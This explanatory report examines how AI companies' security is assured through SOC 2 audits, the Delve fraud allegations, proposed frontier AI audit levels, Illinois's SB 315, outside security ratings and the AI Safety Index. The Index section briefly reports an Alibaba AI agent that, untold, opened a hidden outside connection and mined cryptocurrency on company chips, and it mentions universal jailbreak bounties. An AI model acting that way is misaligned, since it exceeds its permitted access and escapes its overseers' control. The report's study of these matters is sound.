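Suppose a company makes 1,000 access changes in a year and 2% are faulty. An auditor who samples 25 of them has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of seeing no fault. The report would then list no exceptions for this control, although the company had made 20 faulty changes. Any of them might have left a former employee able to read customers' prompts.

If 2% of changes were faulty, an auditor would need to sample 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. A clean sample of 25 rules out only fault rates above about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. A sample that small may be enough to identify a company that ignores its own rules, but it could miss a single forgotten login, which may be all an attacker needs.

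Software can compare the dates for all 1,000 changes, leaving the auditor to test the software and investigate anything odd. But neither sampling nor software finds problems that are missing from the company's records. A list of approved access changes would not show that an xAI employee had published an API key or that a METR researcher's web page had exposed one. Searching public code or scanning for pages that staff have put online would be more likely to find those problems than a larger sample.

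### The allegations against Delve

Investors valued Delve, a company founded in 2023, at $300 million. In March 2026 a former client writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver accused the company of fraud. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that it gave clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote audit conclusions for auditors to sign.

The main evidence is a set of draft reports that Delve left accessible through a public spreadsheet. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, and 493 contained the same sentence about security software. Some drafts included the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had described its systems.

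All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the client had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers during the period. If each client had a 95% chance of having no significant staff change, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than one in 500,000. The reports also shared a grammatical mistake, which suggests that someone copied the results.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports. According to Delve, independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and similar wording is normal because clients use standard templates. Templates could reasonably explain the shared sentence about security software, since many clients could use the same control, but they do not explain why a draft would contain test results before the auditor had anything to test. The drafts are not signed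 reports, however, and comparing them with the signed versions and the auditors' own notes would show whether the auditors did the work.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik admitted that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered clients free new audits and penetration tests, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped using automation involved in the auditors' work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its data. That could explain how the drafts leaked, but not why their results were identical.

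The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Development Corporate reports that Accorp, an audit firm that DeepDelver alleges signed many of the reports, has denied any affiliation with Delve. Several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three of them.

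LiteLLM, the gateway software that criminals poisoned on 24 March, a few days after DeepDelver's post, was reportedly a Delve client. It had advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve handled the certifications.

Nobody has shown that a better audit would have prevented the attack. LiteLLM identified three weaknesses that made the damage worse: a shared system for building software, long-lived publishing credentials, and a security scanner that it had not pinned to a known version. A thorough auditor might have questioned the credentials, but could also have sampled other controls or accepted the arrangement because many software projects work the same way. LiteLLM has since obtained a new SOC 2 Type 2 report through another compliance company, Vanta, and an independent auditor (LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*).

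Other accountants are supposed to catch poor auditors. The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that firms in its programme must have their work reviewed once every three years. A new firm can therefore sell reports for some time before anyone checks their quality, as Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out. An AICPA vice president has warned that some firms rely too heavily on compliance software and too little on their own judgement (Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). The AICPA planned to widen its oversight of SOC 2 reviews from June 2026, according to CertPro.

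Customers can do some checking themselves by asking for the full report, confirming that it covers the product they use, and reading the exceptions. They can also ask the auditor to confirm that it signed the report. DeepDelver recalls that many large customers never looked at its employer's report, while stricter ones asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test that had never happened. The employer lost several of those deals. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be liable for the consequences.

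### Auditing a whole AI developer

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 were designed for companies in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would examine information security, misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

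The paper warns that an accurate audit of one system can give a false impression of the whole company's security. A developer may protect its public API with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its training machines, stored weights or internal code less protected. An auditor who examined only the API could truthfully report that it was secure, even though a thief could take the weights from a research system and run the model without any of the API's protections. Similarly, the chat histories stolen at NEAR AI came from an older system that lacked the company's main privacy technology.

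Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, by how confident an auditor can be in the findings.

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents and interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between written policy and practice; deliberate concealment |
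| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; incident and decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, including their weights; any system, process or decision; staff messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; hardware that somebody tampered with before delivery |
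| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Unknown ways to evade the checks |

These levels differ from RAND's SL1 to SL5, which describe how capable an attacker must be to defeat a company's security. An AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a developer had reached only SL2.

At AAL-1, auditors mostly have to believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they might repeat some of the company's tests or compare its written rules with records of what staff did. They would try to rule out deliberate deception only at the top two levels. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the developer to pay the auditors, so that they would not lose income by reporting bad news.

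Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. When they published the paper in January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult to reach and AAL-4 impossible. One of the few audits they thought had reached AAL-1 was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. That review was not mainly about the company's keys and logs.

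The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain. Some of its many contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies and could gain from more auditing. But the warning about narrow audits does not depend on the cost figures, and a customer can apply it to any SOC 2 report by checking which systems the auditor left out.

An audit can also go out of date quickly, because developers change their models and software every few weeks. The paper suggests checking slow-changing things, such as management, once or twice a year, and having software monitor faster-changing ones continuously. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds. If a developer moved its weights to a new data centre, for example, a finding about the old building's security would lapse.

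### RAND's models for enforcing security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compares seven systems that the United States uses to make organisations follow security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care. It finds that effective systems need a capable organisation in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. If one of these is weak, more companies leave gaps in their security.

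They then outlined three such systems for AI developers and compared them with self-regulation.

| Approach | Who takes part | Main checks | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and penetration tests by the government | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the federal government | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium | Medium |
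| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that volunteer | None required | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on the case studies and expert interviews. Nobody has tried the first three approaches on AI developers and measured the results.

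Under the second and third approaches, companies can stay out if the rules are too strict, so whoever writes the rules has a reason to relax them. Government standards avoid this problem because developers have to take part, and RAND thinks they are the most likely to stop attacks by states. But they would need a new law and would cost companies the most. Mitch and colleagues do not name a single best option. They consider strict government rules reasonable for someone who expects AI to become catastrophically dangerous, and a lighter approach reasonable otherwise.

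### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Most of the act resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must cover cybersecurity in their published safety plans (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

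SB 315 requires audits only of large developers, defined by the same thresholds for computing and revenue ($500 million a year) as in SB 53. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must examine whether the developer complies with the act and assess its internal controls for compliance.

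According to a summary of the act by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and an edited version of the report within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). For a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

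The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a move from disclosure to verification. Verification should make false statements riskier. If a developer promises to review access to its weights every month but does so only twice a year, an auditor can check the promise against its records. Under SB 53, outsiders might learn of the failure only from a whistleblower or after a theft.

Under SB 315, as under SB 53, the developer writes its own plan, which may be weak. SB 315 therefore lacks the common security requirements that RAND considers essential. The developer also chooses the auditor, who will still hope to be hired again next year despite the ban on financial interests. The published summaries will be much more useful if they describe what the auditor examined, how large the samples were and which systems were out of scope.

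The act also does not cover companies that only run other developers' models, and neither does *Frontier AI Auditing*. An inference provider may hold millions of customers' prompts, but those customers will still have to rely on SOC 2 reports, contracts and their own tests.

### Cost, box-ticking and auditors as targets

A large developer can afford an audit. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for a provider with $5 million. Staff would also spend time answering questions. RAND proposes matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources. This helps small companies, but a small provider can hold very sensitive prompts, so its size is a poor guide to the harm a breach could do.

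Very cheap audits have their own problems. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000 for SOC 2, but eventually offered SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. Even if all of that money had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says Delve ran an automated scan instead of the test.

Critics also complain that audits reward paperwork. A company's engineers may spend months collecting screenshots for an auditor instead of removing old keys. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that companies had already turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise" before the allegations against Delve. Financial auditing has had the same problem for longer. Auditors approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard before both collapsed in scandal.

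Brundage and colleagues accept this criticism and propose several remedies. Auditors would choose their own tests and try to break into systems as well as review documents. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. These measures would probably help, but most do not exist yet for AI. In the meantime, a broad penetration test is a useful check on a SOC 2 report, because the testers try to break into the system itself instead of reviewing its policies.

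Auditors also collect information that attackers want. Delve exposed draft reports containing diagrams of its clients' systems, along with signatures and other personal details. METR held keys to unreleased models when a thief stole one of its other keys. An auditor is one more supplier that can leak a company's secrets, and one that works for several developers is a particularly attractive target.

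A developer can reduce this risk by having auditors work in its own offices on computers that it monitors, so that they can read sensitive documents without taking copies away. It can also divide the work among several auditors so that none of them sees everything. These precautions slow the audit and give the developer a chance to watch what the auditors are testing. But many checks do not require sensitive material. To test how well a developer protects its model weights, for instance, an auditor can sit beside an ordinary employee who tries to download them and see whether the system blocks the download.

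## Scorecards based on scans from outside

Rating firms grade a company's security from what they can see over the internet, without the company's cooperation. Insurers use the grades to assess customers, and businesses use them to check suppliers. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* that EU law requires financial companies to monitor their technology suppliers continuously. A bank that buys access to an AI model can check the supplier's rating every day, while a yearly audit report is too infrequent for continuous monitoring.

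### From addresses to a grade

A rater first works out which parts of the internet belong to the company. SecurityScorecard, which rates more than 12 million organisations, searches registration records for a company's domains and matches them to the IP addresses of the company's machines (Sohval, 2024, *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*). It combines its own scans with data from about 40 outside sources.

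Suppose a small inference provider called Larkmoor has 40 internet addresses. The rater connects to each one to see which encryption methods it accepts and which programs respond. If a program reveals its version number, the rater looks it up in a public list of known flaws. The rater also checks the public records that list which machines may send email for Larkmoor, because criminals can forge a company's email more easily without them. It then searches collections of stolen passwords for Larkmoor's email addresses.

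The rater gives each area a score out of 100 and decides how much it should count. Two raters could agree on every score but choose different weights:

| Area | What the scan finds | Score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption settings | Several servers accept an outdated method | 60 | 25% | 10% |
| Open services | One database answers strangers | 70 | 25% | 30% |
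| Known flaws | One server runs software with a known flaw | 80 | 20% | 30% |
| Email protection | One minor mistake | 90 | 10% | 20% |
| Passwords in old breaches | Several employees reused a password | 50 | 20% | 10% |

Telivy, which produces security assessments, combines its section scores as a weighted average:

Final score = sum of (weight × section score) ÷ sum of weights

With this formula, Rater A gives Larkmoor 67.5, a D on SecurityScorecard's scale. Rater B gives it 74, a C. A single mistake can also change the grade. If the flawed server is at an address that Larkmoor gave up last month, Larkmoor's score for known flaws should be 100. Correcting this raises Rater A's total to 71.5, a C.

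SecurityScorecard's method adjusts for company size, unlike Wiz's count of AI companies that had leaked secrets. For each type of problem, a company gets 0 if it has none, 1 if it has the average number for its size, and above 1 if it has more than that. SecurityScorecard adds up these results, weighted by type of problem, and scales the total.

SecurityScorecard weights each problem by how strongly it correlates with breaches. It lists an out-of-date copyright notice on a website as a "high" breach risk, but an exposed Elasticsearch database, a type often used for logs, as "medium". Its separate rating for threat level reverses the order. A company that neglects its website may also neglect its security updates, which could explain the correlation even though nobody can break in through an old copyright notice.

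When a company discloses a breach, SecurityScorecard cuts its score by 10%, for example from 90 to 81. This penalty shrinks to zero over 30 days. About a month after its first notice, Fireworks AI reported that an intruder had reached some customers' secrets. By then, a penalty for the first notice would have largely disappeared.

### Cybernews's grades for ten model providers

Cybernews, whose researchers found 302.ai's open files, also runs the Business Digital Index, which grades companies from A to F. MadTechMag's *Cybernews Business Digital Index reveals major shortcomings in corporate customer data security* (2024) lists the seven areas the index covers: software updates, web security, email protection, system reputation, encryption settings, hosting and past breaches. It does not give their weights, so readers cannot recalculate a grade or see how much each area contributed to it.

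In 2025 Cybernews reported on ten leading providers of language models. Half earned an A, OpenAI got a D and Inflection AI got an F, according to ComplexDiscovery's *AI at Risk*. American providers averaged 87.5 points and Chinese providers 79.5. Business News Wales' *Industry-wide Studies Reveal 'Security Issues in Most AI Tools'* (2025) reports that all ten had weaknesses in their encryption settings, and that only AI21 Labs and Anthropic avoided major hosting problems.

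Problems with encryption settings were common beyond the model providers, affecting 99% of all the companies in the 2024 index. Only 11% of those companies earned an A, so the model providers did much better than the average company. The comparison is rough because the index focused at the time on finance and health care.

Cybernews also counted 1,140 breaches at OpenAI, which Tech.co reported under the headline "OpenAI Has Been Breached More Than 1000 Times". ComplexDiscovery explains that most of these incidents involved users' login details, typically stolen by malicious software on their devices. A service with more users will have more of these thefts, however well it protects its servers. If the index counts them against OpenAI, OpenAI's D grade partly reflects how popular ChatGPT is.

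The figures for employees' passwords are also easy to misread. Business News Wales reports that 35% of Perplexity employees and 33% of those at EleutherAI, a research group, used passwords from earlier breaches. A rater can see that a leaked collection contains an employee's work email address and a password that also appears elsewhere, but without trying to log in, it cannot tell whether the password still opens a company account. The percentage depends on whom the rater counts. If it counts only the 20 employees whose addresses appear in leaked collections, and seven of them reused a password, the result is 35%, even if the company has hundreds of other employees.

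Letter grades from different raters are not interchangeable. An unofficial copy of the Business Digital Index website shows Apple with 70 points and a D, while SecurityScorecard would give a C for 70. The Index's website also offers to help companies fix the problems it finds, which gives its owner a commercial reason to find many.

Cybernews separately graded 52 AI web tools, such as note-taking and scheduling services. It found that 84% had had at least one data breach, and Security Magazine's *Data Security Risk* (2025) reports that 41% got a D or an F. These tools often run on other companies' models, so their results should be kept separate from those for the ten model providers, half of which had documented breaches.

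### The ranking of 500 AI companies

Cybernews used public information, not scans of companies' servers, to score 500 companies on four dimensions for its AI Trustworthiness Ranking 2026. According to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, the companies averaged 32 out of 100 for security, 70 for data privacy, 71 for public perception and 90 for organisational transparency.

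According to Orosa's *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100*, the security score depends on whether a company has a bug bounty programme, an ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report, and a trust page. If the three items count equally, an average of 32 means that the average company had about one of them. A company could score zero despite protecting its keys and logs very well, or get credit for a certificate from a superficial audit.

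Security makes up 20% of the total score and public reviews 35%. The remaining 45% is mostly for data privacy and organisational transparency. A company with no points for security could therefore score 80 overall, which is above the 75 required for the title of "AI Trustworthiness Leader".

Large companies also have an advantage, since they can more easily pay for audits and bug bounties. Companies with more than 5,000 employees averaged 82 overall, and those with ten or fewer averaged 56. Two of the ranking's four advisory board members work for the company that owns Cybernews.

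The results on privacy policies are more informative, because Cybernews wanted to measure the published text itself. It found that 65% of the companies do not clearly state how long they keep users' data, so their customers cannot work out how many old prompts an intruder might find.

### Whether ratings predict breaches

Rating firms report a much higher risk of breaches at companies with bad grades. Hanad and colleagues cite Bitsight, which scores companies from 250 to 900, as stating that those with 400 points or fewer are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those with 700 or more. SecurityScorecard puts the risk, compared with companies that have an A, at 2.9 times for a B, 5.4 for a C, 9.2 for a D and 13.8 for an F.

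Such ratios are more useful to an insurer with thousands of customers than to a clinic choosing between two AI providers. If 0.5% of A-rated companies have a reported breach in a year, then 6.9% of F-rated companies will, and about 93% will not.

The raters are also testing their own products, and their data on breaches is incomplete. Sohval estimates that as many as 60% to 89% of breaches go unreported. SecurityScorecard also lowers a company's score after a breach, so a study that used those later scores would find a link between low scores and breaches even if the ratings predicted nothing.

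Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, avoided this problem by using ratings from before each breach. They worked at universities, although Bitsight supplied the ratings. They compared 257 US hospitals that had reported a breach with 331 similar hospitals that had not. Each extra point on Bitsight's scale went with 0.6% lower odds of a breach. Over 100 points, that compounds to about 45% lower odds:

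0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Choi and Johnson estimated that a hospital with 400 points had a 38% chance of a breach in a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5% to 74%. The intervals included zero at 450 points and above, and most hospitals scored between 600 and 780. The percentages are also too high for ordinary hospitals, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many breaches. Their abstract gives a range of 14% to 33% for hospitals with low ratings, while the main text gives 38% to 49%. The study is reasonable evidence that very low ratings go with more breaches, but it provides little evidence about the difference between a B and a C.

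In *Risky Business* (2019), Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest used Bitsight's measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations to build indicators that "may be related" to overall security. Jacobs worked for Bitsight at the time. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) calls outside ratings an "approximate signal" that misses much of a company's internal security.

Raters also disagree with each other. Hanad and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which raters disagreed substantially about the same organisations. CyberCompare, which advises buyers of security products, asked several raters to scan one of its own test domains and published results from eight. Six reported a missing email protection record, but only three reported a port open for remote logins. Two of the reported problems were not real. CyberCompare notes that the scans took place at different times,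 which could explain some of the differences.

Ten companies are too few to test Cybernews's grades properly. OpenAI, which had a D, lost customers' details in the Mixpanel breach of November 2025, but its own encryption settings had nothing to do with that. Even if three of the ten providers had a breach in the following year and none of the three had an A, that would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in 12 if the grades were meaningless.

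### What the scans miss

Krebs on Security (2018) quotes Mike Lloyd of the security company RedSeal, who compared an outside rating to judging a building's fire risk from a photograph taken across the street. A scan cannot show which employees can read stored prompts, whether a log contains passwords, or where a developer keeps copies of its model weights. Most of the weaknesses behind the AI incidents of 2023 to 2026 would have been hard or impossible for a rater to find:

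| Weakness | Could an outside rater have found it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database without a password | Yes, if the rater checked the right ports |
| METR's web page without a working login | Probably not, because it was on a researcher's personal rented server |
| xAI's published API key | Only by searching public code as well as servers |
| The fault in ChatGPT's cache | No |
| Fireworks AI's access to Uber's storage | No, because the attacker used valid credentials |

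Raters also assign machines to the wrong company. Sarabi, Karir and Liu explain in *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) that no global directory lists who uses each internet address. The regional registries often record only the internet provider, and companies do not have to keep their entries up to date. Cloud companies also move addresses rapidly between customers. Sohval reports that outside experts found that 94% of SecurityScorecard's address assignments were correct. At that rate, two or three of the 40 addresses assigned to Larkmoor would belong to somebody else.

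AI companies are particularly hard to rate because many rent their machines. Sarabi and colleagues argue that scans of internet addresses cannot meaningfully assess an organisation that relies entirely on cloud providers. Even an address correctly attributed to a company may lead to a supplier's equipment. OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to some of its addresses, so a test of the encryption settings there largely assesses Cloudflare.

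A low grade may also be based on little evidence. Hanad and colleagues studied 5,188 sets of results from a commercial rating platform and found that low-scoring sets tended to include fewer checks. Many checks apply only if a company uses a particular technology.

SecurityScorecard acknowledges that it usually cannot detect protections inside a company's network, and that its score will probably be too low when it misses them. Companies can dispute a finding, and SecurityScorecard normally answers within 48 hours, but this takes effort. In a comment on the Krebs on Security article, a reader responsible for a company's security complained of spending a lot of time on SecurityScorecard's findings while real problems inside the network remained.

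### The case for outside ratings

Raters reply that their method is cheap and treats every company alike. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2025) argues that scores save work for both customers and suppliers, and are less subjective than the questionnaires they would replace. ISS-Corporate sells such scores, but it is right that they save work. SecurityScorecard runs daily scans of its customers and the suppliers they follow, and scans other companies about once a week, which is more often than any auditor could visit so many companies. A company can also choose the scope of its SOC 2 report but not of an outside scan, so a scan may find an old server that the company left out of its audit.

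Krebs on Security also argues that a company with lasting public flaws is probably not looking closely at its internal systems either. In 2017 intruders spent 76 days in the databases of the credit bureau Equifax. An expired certificate had disabled the tool that should have detected them taking data out. The following April, Equifax left another expired certificate on a public website for two weeks. A rater could have seen only the second certificate, but both suggest that nobody was tracking certificates. This example was chosen with hindsight, but the hospital study offers some support for the argument.

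SecurityScorecard shows subscribers the individual problems behind each grade, while press reports about AI developers usually give just the letter. The list of problems is more useful to a customer. For example, an open database is a reason to call an inference provider the same day, even if its overall grade is an A.

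## Scorecards based on published documents and expert grading

For some scorecards, graders read what AI developers publish, such as safety plans and privacy policies, instead of running scans. They sometimes also send the companies a survey, and then assign scores. These scorecards can cover things a scan can't reveal, such as which attackers a company wants to keep away from its model weights, but the graders usually have to trust what the company tells them.

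### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Institute staff gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and model test results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

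Seven outside experts then graded the companies:

1. Each reviewer read the evidence in the domains they knew best and gave every company one letter per domain.
2. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F.
3. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain.
4. It averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The Future of Life Institute appears to round letter grades down, so Anthropic got a C+ rather than a B-, which starts at 2.7. One passage in the full report also gives OpenAI a C+, but the report's tables and the institute's two-page summary give it a C for the same score.

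The reviewers' published biographies describe experts in AI research and policy. None mentions a career in information security, which matters if readers use the grades to judge how well a company protects its systems.

### Security evidence in the Index

The Future of Life Institute describes the Index on its website as covering "key safety and security domains". But according to the full report, the institute cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, such as whether a model could help someone hack a bank.

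A few of the 37 indicators touch on the security of a company's systems. The indicator for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, mainly concerns how models behave. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, but its programme also accepts reports of badly configured systems. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Meta's programme for its AI products pays up to $30,000 and is limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model.

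The user privacy indicator covers whether a company trains its models on users' data by default and whether customers can run its models on their own machines. All nine companies train on some users' data by default, though several make exceptions for business customers. Running a model privately keeps prompts away from its developer, but the indicator doesn't measure how well developers protect the prompts they store or which employees can read them.

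The survey's sections cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and general safety practices. OpenAI used a free-text box at the end to add information about its security, including its general bug bounty programme and cybersecurity research grants. This shows that OpenAI has ways to learn about flaws, but not how quickly it fixes them.

The Index also compares the companies' safety frameworks (their published plans for managing severe risks) and lists serious incidents. The table shows the evidence most closely related to infrastructure security.

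| Company | Overall score | Plans or commitments | Security or privacy incidents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections; explore new security measures as AI automates research | A state-backed group used Claude Code to attack others |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Security controls for models that reach "High" capability | None |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | RAND-style security levels that rise with a model's capability | None |
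| Meta | 1.32 | Usage limits, identity checks and logging against misuse in cyberattacks | None |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No framework of its own; signed Chinese commitments to encrypt operational data and control access | Its chatbot collected more data than users had authorised |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Same as Z.ai | An AI agent in training opened a hidden connection to an outside machine |
| xAI | 0.65 | Model training, instructions and filters | None |
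| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Same as Z.ai | The database without a password |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No framework of its own; signed international commitments that mention securing unreleased weights | Hackers stole 450 code repositories |

The Alibaba incident is unusual because the intruder was the company's own model. It also used some of Alibaba's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A firewall flagged the strange outgoing traffic before the researchers noticed it. The repositories stolen from Mistral held source code and training data, and the thieves threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected.

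The list of incidents is uneven. It includes DeepSeek's open database, but not the API key that an xAI employee published or OpenAI's loss of customer details through Mixpanel, though both happened before June 2026. The institute may have considered them too minor, since the indicator covers serious actual or potential harm. Still, an empty cell in the last column does not mean a company had no security incidents.

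In the same list, the entry for Alibaba Cloud includes survey answers about emergency response, although Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers match Z.ai's almost word for word. The institute seems to have put them under the wrong company, so reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's emergency drills.

In a comparison of how companies let customers modify models, the institute also describes the weights of the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba as "protected". In context, this means that the companies have not published them, which is not evidence that the weights would be hard to steal.

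### How little security can weigh

Suppose an index has six equal domains, each with six equal indicators. Raising one indicator from an F to an A adds 4.0 points to one of 36 grades, so the total rises by:

4.0 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.11

A company could therefore go from the worst possible security to excellent security and gain about a tenth of a grade point. In the real Index, the domains have between four and ten indicators. If the indicators within each domain counted equally, those closest to infrastructure security would have these effects:

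| Domain | Number of indicators | Closest to infrastructure security | Gain from raising one indicator from F to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Bug bounties | 0.11 |
| Current Harms | 9 | User privacy; major incidents | 0.07 each |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk treatment | 0.17 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Reporting of serious incidents | 0.07 |

Raising all five indicators from an F to an A would add about 0.49, or half a letter grade. Even this overstates the role of security, because they also cover other matters. "Risk treatment", for example, includes preventing misuse by customers and showing that a model is safe, as well as keeping models away from unauthorised people.

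Reviewers choose how much each indicator matters and give a single letter grade for the whole domain. One reviewer might mark DeepSeek down heavily for its open database, while another might care much more about how its models answer dangerous questions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot find out how much each indicator actually counted.

One reviewer's opinion about security would usually have a small effect on a company's score. If five reviewers grade a domain and one raises a company's grade by a full letter, the domain score rises by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03. But OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, so even that small change would have raised its overall grade. A one-step difference between two companies therefore deserves little attention.

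*Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), an article for people who run websites and online shops, mistakenly presents the Index's grades as measures of the security of the company that receives their customers' data. The mistake is easy to make in Spanish, where *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security". An online shop that used the grades to choose Anthropic over Google DeepMind would be relying on a score that partly reflects military contracts and whistleblower policies.

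### Grading the protection of weights

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks, examines safety frameworks in more detail. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for one of its six domains but had its own reviewers do the scoring. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) applies 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. Total scores range from 8% to 35%.

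SaferAI uses "containment" for measures that control access to a model, mainly by protecting its weights. It grades companies on whether they define these measures precisely for each level of risk, show that the measures are strong enough, and have an independent party verify them. These are good criteria. A promise of "industry-standard security" fails the first, and a list of measures such as encryption and background checks may fail the second by giving no reason to think they would stop a criminal group.

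Graders can learn from Google DeepMind's framework how much security the company recommends for models with different capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework recommends security slightly above RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. One of the institute's reviewers praised this as "sound RAND-based security-level mapping".

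The praise is for Google DeepMind's plan, which follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels but does not commit to the specific measures RAND lists. The company could therefore aim for SL3 without, for example, requiring several people to approve each sensitive action. The framework also does not prove which level the company has reached. To answer SaferAI's questions about strength and verification, a grader would need test results and an outside reviewer's findings.

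Most of the 65 criteria concern parts of risk management other than protecting the weights, such as how much risk the company will accept and who can stop a release. A company with a low total, such as 35%, may therefore guard its weights carefully but lose points because it sets no numerical limits on risk. The containment score is more useful than the total for judging protection against theft.

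### Transparency scores and AI Lab Watch

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers on disclosure, not safety. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, one indicator covers whether a company discloses how it prevents theft of its model weights, and another covers whether it discloses its procedure for reporting security incidents. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

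Developers can earn these points with clear, accurate answers, even if the answers describe weak protection for their model weights. A developer with an excellent system can't earn them if it keeps the system secret. IBM's score is therefore good evidence that it publishes far more than xAI, but almost no evidence about which company's weights would be easier to steal.

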